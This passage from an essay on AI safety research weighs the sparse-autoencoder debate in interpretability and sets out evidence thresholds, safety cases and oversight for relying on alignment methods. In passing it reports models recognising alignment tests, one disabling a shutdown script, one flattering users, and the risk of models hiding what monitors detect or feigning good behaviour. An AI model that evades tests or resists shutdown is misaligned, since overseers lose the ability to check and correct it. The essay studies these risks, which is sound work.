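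Smith and colleagues would have taken it as a good sign if the autoencoders had come close to the probe while working in a different way, but the size of the gap worried them. They were therefore not asking a young method to beat mature ones, a demand to which one could object that it brings back the problem of innovation.

A more serious objection is that a probe is the ideal tool for finding a concept that a person has already defined, but a model may use a slightly different concept. Someone in the discussion with Marks compares this to a general with foreign soldiers whose idea of honour differs from his own. He will predict their behaviour better if he understands their idea, even though it is worse for identifying what he would call honourable. Similarly, an autoencoder might do worse than a probe at recognising "harmful intent" because it had correctly found the model's own version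 of the concept. It would have been fairer to test whether the autoencoder's features predict what the model does next.

Amodei describes a test at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it without being told what to look for. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's researchers count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

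This success is weaker evidence than it seems because the investigators also had the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind's researchers note that some solutions amounted to an elaborate search through those documents, and Marks agrees that an ordinary search by meaning was a good alternative. So the experiment shows that autoencoders can help people discover something unexpected, but not that people needed them to do it.

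The DeepMind team had a similar experience when a latent for question marks in its autoencoder led it to discover that only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions. A probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harmful intent. The team fixed the data and thinks it might never have noticed the problem without the autoencoder, though Kantamneni and colleagues found problems like this with simpler methods. The fix also helped the linear probe in the later comparison, so the published scores slightly understate the autoencoder's contribution.

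### What did Google DeepMind give up?

In March, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", where SAE stands for sparse autoencoder. They still planned to do interpretability research, on models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between versions of a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) misdescribe the announcement in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, writing that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. Later in the article, they describe sparse autoencoders as the area that DeepMind had deprioritised.

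By December, the team's position had changed much more than it had in March. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and begun to include methods that do not look inside a model. But it still wanted people to work on interpretability and still used sparse autoencoders.

No single test persuaded Smith and colleagues to move away from sparse autoencoders. Other groups had found autoencoders disappointing for steering models and for making them forget dangerous knowledge. The features also had faults, and the clearest successes were on rather contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of computer code. Smith and colleagues also explain that the field's large investment made most sense when it seemed autoencoders might transform the rest of interpretability.

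To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a big research programme costs 8. It has a 20% chance of finding a model's true units, which would be worth 50, and it will produce a handy tool worth 3 in any case. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 50 + 3 = 13, well above its cost. If bad results cut the chance to 2%, the expected gain falls to 4, which is less than the programme costs. A small project that costs 2 and only improves the tool would still be worthwhile. Someone with these estimates would do roughly what the DeepMind team did.

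### What the critics and defenders disagree about

The argument soon spread from autoencoders to interpretability as a whole. Amodei, Sharkey, and Hendrycks and Hiscott all contributed to it in the first half of 2025. In August, Potts (2025) of Stanford University replied to the critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In December, days after the DeepMind team set out its pragmatic vision, Gao (2025) of OpenAI answered it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

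| | What is established so far | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Promising, but too undeveloped for laws to require its use | Invest much more |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Almost no useful results in a decade | Scale it down and study models at a higher level |
| Sharkey | Current methods have serious unsolved problems | Look for new foundations |
| Potts | No success story in safety yet | Invest for the long term, but test behaviour first |
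| Google DeepMind | Useful partial results; full understanding is far off | Move most additional effort to practical tasks |
| Gao | Every method fails the strictest tests | Keep trying for full understanding |

The middle column, on acceptance, shows much less disagreement than the right-hand column, on pursuit. Nobody in the middle column thinks interpretability can already certify a model as safe. Even Amodei, the most prominent supporter of interpretability, writes that it would be too early to require companies to scan their models. But he is willing to "bet strongly" that within five to ten years such scans will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

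Kantamneni and colleagues had made the same distinction about their own results in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. They wrote that it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious kind of autoencoder, but that this is different from believing the current ones are great.

Hendrycks and Hiscott review a series of interpretability methods that caused excitement and then disappointment. For example, researchers in 2021 seemed to have found what one neuron in a language model did, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that, for planning purposes, "we should assume it will not work out". The second conclusion is sensible advice about what to rely on, since a company should not release a dangerous model in the hope that somebody will learn to interpret it in time. But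 it does not establish the first, because the same company could still fund the research generously.

They also doubt that anyone could summarise the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, in a paragraph that a person can grasp. If that were possible, a much smaller model could presumably do the same work. Any summary will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Potts replies that neural networks are closed systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Neither argument settles much. A complete explanation may well be impossible to hold in one's head, but an investigator may only need to know why a model did one particular thing.

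Potts also recalls that experts once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and is wary of dismissing any field outright. This is a good reason for caution, but people remember the mocked ideas that succeeded, and many others must have deserved the mockery. His concession about safety is more informative. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and corrected it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at its features. If Potts had to judge a model's risks himself, he would rely mainly on people trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when that stops working.

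Several of these writers have a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, the higher-level method he recommends instead. Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage, and Sharkey's team works on a proposed successor to sparse autoencoders. They may still be right, but these stakes are a reason to give more weight to results that disappointed the researchers who reported them, as the DeepMind team's did.

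### A crisis in Kuhn's sense?

Sharkey interprets the episode through Kuhn. In his view, mechanistic interpretability was never preparadigmatic, because it took its concepts and methods from neuroscience. Sparse autoencoders dominated its second wave, which by 2025 had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense, with unsolved problems piling up and researchers questioning basic assumptions.

One of these problems is *feature splitting*, where a small autoencoder may have a single feature for a concept that a larger one divides into several. Another is *absorption*, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on elephants because there is a separate elephant feature. Someone who saw the animal feature inactive could wrongly conclude that the model was not representing an animal. If features were the units a model computes with,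 they should not depend on the size of the autoencoder a researcher trains.

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is *parameter decomposition*, which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. The parts must add up to the original weights, so in theory none can be missing, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Sharkey argues that the method could solve several of the old problems together, which is a reason to pursue it. He does not ask anyone to accept it yet, because it did not work reliably or on large models when he wrote.

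Not everyone agrees that the field has a real paradigm. An earlier post, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, describes a hypothetical researcher studying a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. She decides that it must stand for several unrelated things. A physicist would recognise it as entropy, a single concept that she lacks. Some of the jumbled neurons that prompted the search for sparse autoencoders could likewise represent single concepts that researchers lack. If so, a method that breaks them into parts with familiar names would make the results easier to read but move researchers further from the truth.

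Marks also questions whether the bad results behind the supposed crisis were about sparse autoencoders at all. He thinks even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced better probes. A linear probe works without anyone understanding the model's internals, so he takes its better performance to mean that interpretability in general has fewer uses than people thought. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a method that does badly at it is less useful whatever the reason. Both can be right. The tests gave reason to value autoencoders less as detectors, but could not show whether the features were false or merely unhelpful.

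### Pragmatic or ambitious?

In response, the DeepMind team proposes judging interpretability by what it helps people do. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. When they explore out of curiosity, they should stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and check whether they have learned anything that makes a difference to such a task.

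The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction for "this is a test" from the difference between the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, despite years of work on them. The DeepMind team notes that subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

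Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model wrote rather than look inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions clearly put shutdown first, it always complied. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, sums up Nanda's more modest aim as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to cover the rest.

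Gao wants to understand neural networks completely. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by changing settings until it works, without knowing why. The fix may fail when something else changes, and future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee its failure.

He also argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a mechanism of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models that are easier to understand, which is a different task from explaining an existing one. Gao expects the method to extend to existing models. Much work remains, since the possible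 next step he suggests is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

One objection to Gao is that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable model contains as much detail as the world it has learned about. To be sure of any answer about the model, a person would have to rule out hidden exceptions everywhere inside it. An argument in Gao's favour is that developers who keep using a signal from inside a model to improve its behaviour may teach the model to hide what the signal detects, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

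The two visions differ less than their names suggest. The DeepMind team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argues only that the next researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. Gao does not ask everyone to join him. They disagree mainly about how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how much the first dangerous systems will resemble current ones. The DeepMind team thinks that very powerful AI may arrive within two to five years and that the first dangerous systems will look much like current ones, which makes practice on current models valuable. If Gao is right that they will look very different, much of that practice could be wasted.

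A reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The team agrees that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity without a use in mind, but thinks too many already do. It also admits that it cannot easily tell how many people work on full reverse-engineering, so its advice about what the next researcher should work on is partly based on a guess.

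### What 2026 has added

In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well have found the true features. They made artificial activations by mixing about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

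TopK did far better when all the directions were equally common, recovering 99.9%. But TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active, and the researchers had set that number correctly. In another artificial experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it could use 50 latents instead of 20. Nobody knows the correct number for a real language model, or whether there is one.

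Korznikov and colleagues then went back to real models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Having latents that people can describe | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

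Researchers had based much of their optimism on tests like these, and a partly random autoencoder nearly matches a trained one on all of them. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's true features. The result does not prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real, because in one of the partly random versions each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. A direction that started with no similarity to a true feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

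In October 2026 Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and reached a more moderate view than either side in 2025. In one comparison of ways to control which language a model answers in, a direction computed from the model's ordinary activations scored 84.5, while one computed from an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Results can also depend heavily on small choices, such as the wording of a prompt. In one study of how a model judges whether a film review is positive, a method based on autoencoders improved results by 37 points with one wording and 3 with another.

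They recommend an ordinary probe for detecting something specified in advance, and a direction from the ordinary activations for controlling a model. An autoencoder makes more sense for exploring a model without a fixed question, or for asking many different questions with the same set of features. The DeepMind team had concluded much the same. But many of the studies in the review date from 2026, so the work continued after one leading team retreated.

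### Was the concentration a mistake?

Fischer's distinction between a project's worth beforehand and its worth once the results are in applies to sparse autoencoders. In 2023 there was a good case for trying them, because the problem was real, the method was well known in other fields, and the first results were striking. Even a small chance of finding a model's true units could justify having several teams work on them.

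The growth of 2024 is harder to defend, because researchers could have run informative tests much sooner. Linear probes were already several years old and took little computing to train. Testing an interpretability method with random parts was not new either. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to a model. The maps hardly changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the model with random values. That finding should have warned researchers that a convincing result may have little to do with what a model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues' version of the test took half a day of computing for each autoencoder.

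In the field's defence, a bad result in 2023 might have meant only that the autoencoders were still crude. Smith and colleagues say that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one. The large comparisons of 2025 also used collections of autoencoders published in 2024, so some of the earlier work produced the tools that researchers used to find the method's limits. But a small early comparison would still have been useful, because researchers could have judged each new design by whether it narrowed the gap instead of by its reconstruction error.

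Researchers also neglected a simple alternative. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher recalls that in 2023 his group got very good results, both in classifying text and in steering a model, by subtracting the average activations for one class of examples from those for another. The results appeared only as one figure in a paper about something else. Three years later, the same method performed best in the comparison on controlling a model's language. One recollection is weak evidence, especially from someone whose own work went unnoticed, but it suggests that the crowding may have drawn attention away from a useful method.

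So the early work looks like a reasonable pursuit, but the later expansion looks like a mistake that better tests could have limited. A more confident judgment would require knowing how many people and how much computing power went into sparse autoencoders compared with probes and steering, and nobody seems to have published those figures. Grant proposals and internal plans from 2023 and 2024 would also help. If researchers specified in them which results would lead them to stop, and those results did not appear until 2025, the expansion was more reasonable than it now seems. If researchers promised only a lower reconstruction error, their funders had no way to find out that the approach was failing.

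## When does alignment need evidence that an approach is correct?

Nobody in the argument over sparse autoencoders thought that interpretability could already certify a model as safe. Companies release new models anyway, and each time they have to rely on some method of judging safety, even if it is only a set of tests. They may need much stronger evidence to rely on a method than the foundation's board needs to fund research.

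People can make three decisions about an alignment approach. A researcher may work on it for a few years. A funder, a large company or a government may commit the field to it. A developer may rely on it when releasing an AI system. If the approach is wrong, the researcher has lost a few years, the field may also have lost the groups working on other approaches, and the developer may have put the public in danger.

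### Using a method without believing in it

A developer who relies on a method is doing more than pursuing it, but may not think it correct. The philosopher Hakob Barseghyan calls this *using* a theory, as distinct from accepting or pursuing it. A community uses a theory when it finds the theory an adequate tool for some practical purpose. For example, engineers use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, though physicists accepted general relativity in its place around 1920.

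Different communities can also take different stances towards the same theory. The textbook chapter *The Laws of Scientific Change* presents a general theory of how science changes. Researchers in scientonomy, the young field built around that theory, accept it, but by the chapter's own account, most historians and philosophers of science pursue it at best. Similarly, an interpretability group may accept a claim about its own method that a regulator has no reason to accept yet.

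For example, many researchers use reinforcement learning from human feedback without accepting it as a solution to alignment. Companies train their products with it, and it works fairly well for most requests. But it depends on people's judgements of a model's answers, so these researchers expect it to fail with systems whose work people cannot judge.

A developer who relies on a method to detect deception in a language model still needs good evidence that it works well enough on that model and in that setting, but doesn't have to show that the approach behind it is correct in general. Engineers know roughly where Newton's mechanics goes wrong: near the speed of light, in very strong gravity and at the scale of atoms. No bridge comes close to any of these conditions, so they have excellent evidence that the theory is accurate enough for bridges. Nobody has established such limits for methods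 of detecting deception in language models.

### The risk of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument that how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought we should demand a great deal of evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and much less that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers now call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

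Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more assurance that the vaccine is safe than a vet about to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who simply "accepted" that it was safe could not serve both of them, but one who reported a probability would let each decide whether it was high enough.

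Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. This is not very convincing, because someone can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence.

*Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) raised a more serious difficulty. Scientists also make uncertain choices while estimating a probability, and those choices can cause harm too. Its main example is research on dioxins, toxic by-products of some industries. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while not counting them may leave people exposed to a poison. People who receive the probability usually can't see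 how the pathologist resolved these cases.

Alignment researchers face the same choice when they classify a model's answers. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are clearly lies and another 40 could be lies or honest mistakes. The model lies 1% of the time if those 40 are all counted as mistakes and 5% if they are all counted as lies. Jeffrey's proposal still works reasonably well if the researchers report both figures, because a developer deciding whether to release the model can then use the higher one.

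### One approach, three thresholds

If the foundation's board has a probability, it can work out whether that probability is high enough for each decision. Let *p* be the probability that an approach works, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. Count doing nothing as zero. The expected value of acting is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and acting is better than doing nothing if

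*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *L*, so the board should act if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit, so doubling both doesn't change it. For example, a hypothetical approach might have a 30% chance of working.

| Decision | Loss if it fails (*L*) | Benefit if it works (*B*) | Threshold | Expected value at *p* = 0.3 |
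|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on it | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | +2 |
| Commit the field to it, with no easy way back | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | −1 |
| Rely on it to release a system | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | −69 |

The same approach is well worth working on, but not quite good enough to justify a commitment and far from good enough to justify a release. So a researcher who works on it and a regulator who refuses to trust it may agree completely about the evidence.

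The board's estimate of 0.3 is probably rough, given how poorly experts predict which good proposals will succeed. If the true figure could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, working on the approach is still worthwhile and relying on it is still reckless. But whether to commit to it, the decision that concerns the board most, depends on where in that range the figure falls.

Reducing the loss may be easier than improving the estimate. Much of the loss from a failed commitment comes from the groups that closed in the meantime. If the board could halve the loss, from 4 to 2, by keeping a few of those groups going, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and the approach would meet it, with an expected value of +0.4. The board could therefore spend up to 0.4 on preserving its ability to switch approaches. Contracts that expire, equipment that other approaches can use and a reserve of unspent money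 would all help.

Developers can reduce their losses too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth", a series of separate safeguards. OpenAI keeps models in sealed environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before releasing them to the public. A central system can stop model output in a training or evaluation job within 35 seconds of being told to. Stopping the output limits the damage if somebody notices the problem in time, but it can't recover data an agent has already sent elsewhere.

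Suppose a second safeguard would prevent 90% of the harm if the invented method failed. The loss falls from 99 to 9.9, but the threshold for release falls only to about 0.91. If the safeguard would prevent 99% of the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.5. To justify releasing a method with a 30% chance of working, the safeguard would have to prevent about 99.6% of the harm, so the developer would in effect be relying on the safeguard instead of the method. The calculation also fails if a model can get past both the method and the safeguard.

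Research can itself be dangerous, which raises the threshold for pursuing it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. If testing the invented approach required training such a model, and a failure would do 20 units of harm on top of the wasted grant, the threshold for working on it would rise from 0.1 to 0.7. The approach would then not be worth pursuing even as a research project until somebody found a safer way to test it.

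### How much evidence would be enough?

The invented approach starts with a 0.3 probability of working, and a release requires 0.99. Suppose researchers have a test that a working approach always passes and a useless one passes a fifth of the time. One pass raises the probability to 0.68, which is already enough for the field to commit to the approach. Three passes raise it to 0.98, and a fourth raises it above 0.99.

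This makes certification look easy because it assumes that each pass is independent of the others. Suppose there is an initial 5% chance that the approach is useless but will pass every test of this kind, perhaps because the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them. Then the probability that the approach is correct can't rise above 0.3 / 0.35, or about 0.86, however many tests it passes. More evidence of this kind will never justify a release, although one or two passes still justify a commitment.

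Medical researchers have faced a version of this problem. *The Laws of Scientific Change* tells an invented story, based on the history of drug testing, about scientists testing a series of sleeping pills. At first they give a pill to people with insomnia and ask whether they slept better. Then they realise that diet or exercise could explain the improvement, so they add a group that gets no pill. After learning that people can improve just because they think they are taking medicine, they give that group sugar pills. When they find that researchers can unwittingly reveal who has the real pill, they hide this from the researchers too. They demand more of each new drug because they have learned another way a test can mislead them.

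Alignment researchers are at an earlier point in such a history. They know that models can recognise tests and that training can teach a model to hide what a monitor looks for, so they should now be less convinced by a test that would have persuaded them a few years ago. Sugar pills control for patients' expectations fairly well, but nobody has an equally good way to stop a capable model from noticing that it is being tested.

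Testing also has statistical limits. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand uses, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about three million for less than once in a million. These figures hold only if the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that no finite set of observations can generally certify that a system is aligned on an unlimited range of inputs. A developer can avoid this limit by restricting what users can ask the system to do, but a general-purpose model is valuable because people can ask it anything.

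### Making the case for safety

Other dangerous industries have a standard way to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted them.

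A safety case starts from a main claim, such as "this model will not cause severe harm as a customer-service agent over the next six months". Its writers divide this into smaller claims. They might argue that the model lacks the skills to carry out a serious cyberattack, or that it has them but a monitor will stop it. They then have to explain why their evidence supports each claim. If the model failed a hundred hacking exercises, they must argue that the exercises were hard enough to matter and that the model performed as well as it could. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for putting evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports it.

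Some proposals tie the argument to a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes safety cases as explanations of why the chance of a catastrophe would stay below an acceptable level while a system is in use. In the example above, the 0.99 threshold for relying on a method makes a chance of failure above 1% unacceptable. Methods for supporting such a number are still immature, and it is an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

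Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the substance. In aviation, engineers identify hazards before they build anything, reduce them through the design, and keep revising the case until the aircraft retires. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step, so a lack of crashes in tests would never be enough to show that it's safe. AI developers, by contrast, often write the safety case after training and argue that they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

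This criticism is fair, but the remedy is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Aircraft engineers know why a thicker part is less likely to break. AI developers can document every training choice and still not know which ones made the model more honest, so a complete development record may be much weaker evidence for an AI model than for an engine.

A safety case can also become what assurance engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases because he thinks that writing them harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout a project. Both seem right, since people look for support when they have a conclusion to defend, and someone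 who starts listing hazards on the first day doesn't have one yet.

A related worry is that nobody involved may understand the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. This now looks less certain, because a company could ask an AI model to write a persuasive safety case that none of its staff could defend under questioning. The person who approves a release should therefore be able to produce the document and also explain the system, its setting and why the evidence is sufficient.

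OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to research. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

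The journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's intended review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Once the safety case is complete, someone outside the team that wrote it looks for holes, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a weakness that could undermine the case, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

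The dissenting report is a sensible defence against paper safety. The vetoes lower one inductive risk, approving a dangerous run, but raise the other, rejecting a safe one. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently and any of them can veto a run, they will together approve only 0.8% of dangerous runs but block 27% of safe ones. This is worthwhile when a dangerous run would be far worse than a delay. In practice, the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they will often make the same mistake.

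They may also weigh the losses differently from everyone else. In the earlier example, a release could do 99 units of harm or 1 unit of good. If the company kept the whole benefit but bore only 4 units of the harm, its own threshold would be 0.8 instead of 0.99. It could follow the formula honestly and still take a risk the public would refuse. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors can correct a biased estimate of *p*, but unless they can also stop a release, the company still chooses the threshold.

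### How pursuit can pass for acceptance

A field can come to rely on an approach gradually, without anyone deciding that the evidence is good enough. The discussion so far has left this out by giving each decision its own threshold, as if someone always made it deliberately.

When more researchers work on an approach, they produce more results, including false ones. Suppose the approach does not work, and each experiment has a 5% chance of seeming to show that it does. Ten experiments a year will produce one misleading success every two years on average, while a hundred will produce five a year. If researchers publish only their successes, an outsider will see a growing literature in favour of the approach. The board can allow for this by asking how many experiments people ran, but that number will often be hard to find out.

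Meanwhile, the people who could expose the mistake may stop working on the alternatives. The 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders were informative because researchers could compare the autoencoders with good linear probes. If everyone who knew how to build such probes had switched to autoencoders, the tests would have used worse probes, and autoencoders would have looked better.

Institutions then make plans that depend on the approach. A company builds its training process around a certain monitor, a regulator writes the monitor into a standard, and auditors learn to check for it. Replacing the monitor would now be expensive, which is a good practical reason to keep it for a while but isn't evidence that it works. People who join later may assume that someone has already shown that it does.

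The threshold can move during this process without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, a commitment that preserved some rival groups required a probability of 0.25, and the approach passed with 0.3. If those groups run out of money and close, the commitment then requires 0.4. The field is now in a position it would not have been justified in choosing, even though the evidence hasn't changed and nobody has made a new decision.

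Research programmes do not inevitably move from pursuing a method to relying on it. Google DeepMind's team, for example, cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Nobody seems to have measured how often the move happens. The danger is probably greatest for methods that companies have already built into their products, because researchers can abandon a topic much more easily than a company can replace a safeguard.

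### Can researchers commit without believing?

Researchers could prevent the slide by repeatedly reminding everyone that their approach is probably wrong, but research often goes better if some people are stubborn. A researcher who gives an approach a 30% chance and mentions those odds at every setback may not persist long enough to find out whether it works.

Fleisher calls the attitude he recommends here *endorsement*. Someone who endorses a theory defends it against critics, takes it as a premise when she plans her research, and does not drop it at the first bad result. She doesn't have to believe it. One of her reasons can be that her commitment helps the field as a whole, for example because few others are developing the theory. If ten theories compete and none is far ahead, it would be odd for each of ten groups to believe its own theory, but the field may benefit if each group argues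 for its own as well as it can.

When a researcher endorses a claim, her endorsement guides how she behaves in research but need not guide her other decisions. An alignment researcher could argue at a conference that her monitor detects deception, design her next five experiments on that assumption, and then tell a company that the monitor has only a 30% chance of working on its new model. This would not be dishonest if both audiences understood what she was doing.

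Other researchers may know that conference talks express endorsement and not necessarily belief, but the company might not, and a regulator who reads the paper will probably take "our method detects deception" as a claim the researcher believes. It would help if anyone who wants to rely on a method asked its developers directly how likely it is to work on a specific model for a specific use. The developers' estimate may still be too high, because people who defend a view for years tend to become convinced of it, so it is worth asking a rival for an estimate too.

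Endorsement also supports concentration less than it seems to. It can justify one group's commitment to a neglected approach because that group adds something to the field. If most of the field has already joined the approach, the same reason favours endorsing something else. Researchers could still concentrate on an approach without believing it is correct, but they would need another reason, such as that the approach achieves nothing until most of the field is working on it.

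### What if there is no time to find out?

The case for demanding 0.99 before a release assumes the developer can wait, and some people think there may not be time. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that there were only about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. The leading companies seemed to plan on improving their existing methods step by step and using AI to help with the rest. He thought this was the nearest thing to a plausible plan, but that it should have been the fallback. He feared it would leave people in an ambiguous position, where they would have to either gamble on a superhuman system or block one they ought to release, for instance to stay ahead of China.

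The formula can take account of this. Suppose that waiting would itself do harm, *D*, because a less careful rival would release something worse. Acting is then better than waiting if

*p* > (*L* − *D*) / (*L* + *B*)

If failure means a loss of 99 and success a benefit of 1, an approach with a 30% chance of working passes only if waiting would mean a loss of more than 69. So a deadline can justify relying on a method that nobody should accept, but only if waiting would be nearly as harmful as the method's failure. This might be true in a real emergency, but it is much harder to believe when the alternative is waiting three months or losing some customers.

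The same conclusion does not follow from the shorter argument, which people sometimes make, that a company should use the best method available, because being the best only makes a method better than the others. If one method has a 30% chance of working and its nearest rival 20%, releasing the system with the first has an expected value of −69 and with the second −79. If waiting does no harm, both are far worse than not releasing it.

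The harm from waiting is also hard to estimate honestly, because the developer usually wants to release. Two companies can each say they must go ahead because the other will, and both predictions will be correct. An agreement to wait would remove the deadline for both, but it would have to include everyone who could build a similar system, and each party would need a way to check that the others were complying.

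Even so, researchers face time pressure. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that AI capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices and that some risks now emerge during development, before any release. Researchers may therefore be unable to reach 99% confidence before the next model arrives.

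A developer in that position can still release the model to fewer people. Suppose that a version for a few hundred closely supervised users would do 0.2 units of harm if the method failed and 0.5 units of good if it worked. The release is then worthwhile if the method has more than about a 29% chance of working, so a 30% chance is just enough to justify it, even without a deadline. The trial would also produce evidence about the model in real use. But if the main fear is that the model will behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending, a few hundred uneventful conversations will do little to raise the estimated chance that the method works.
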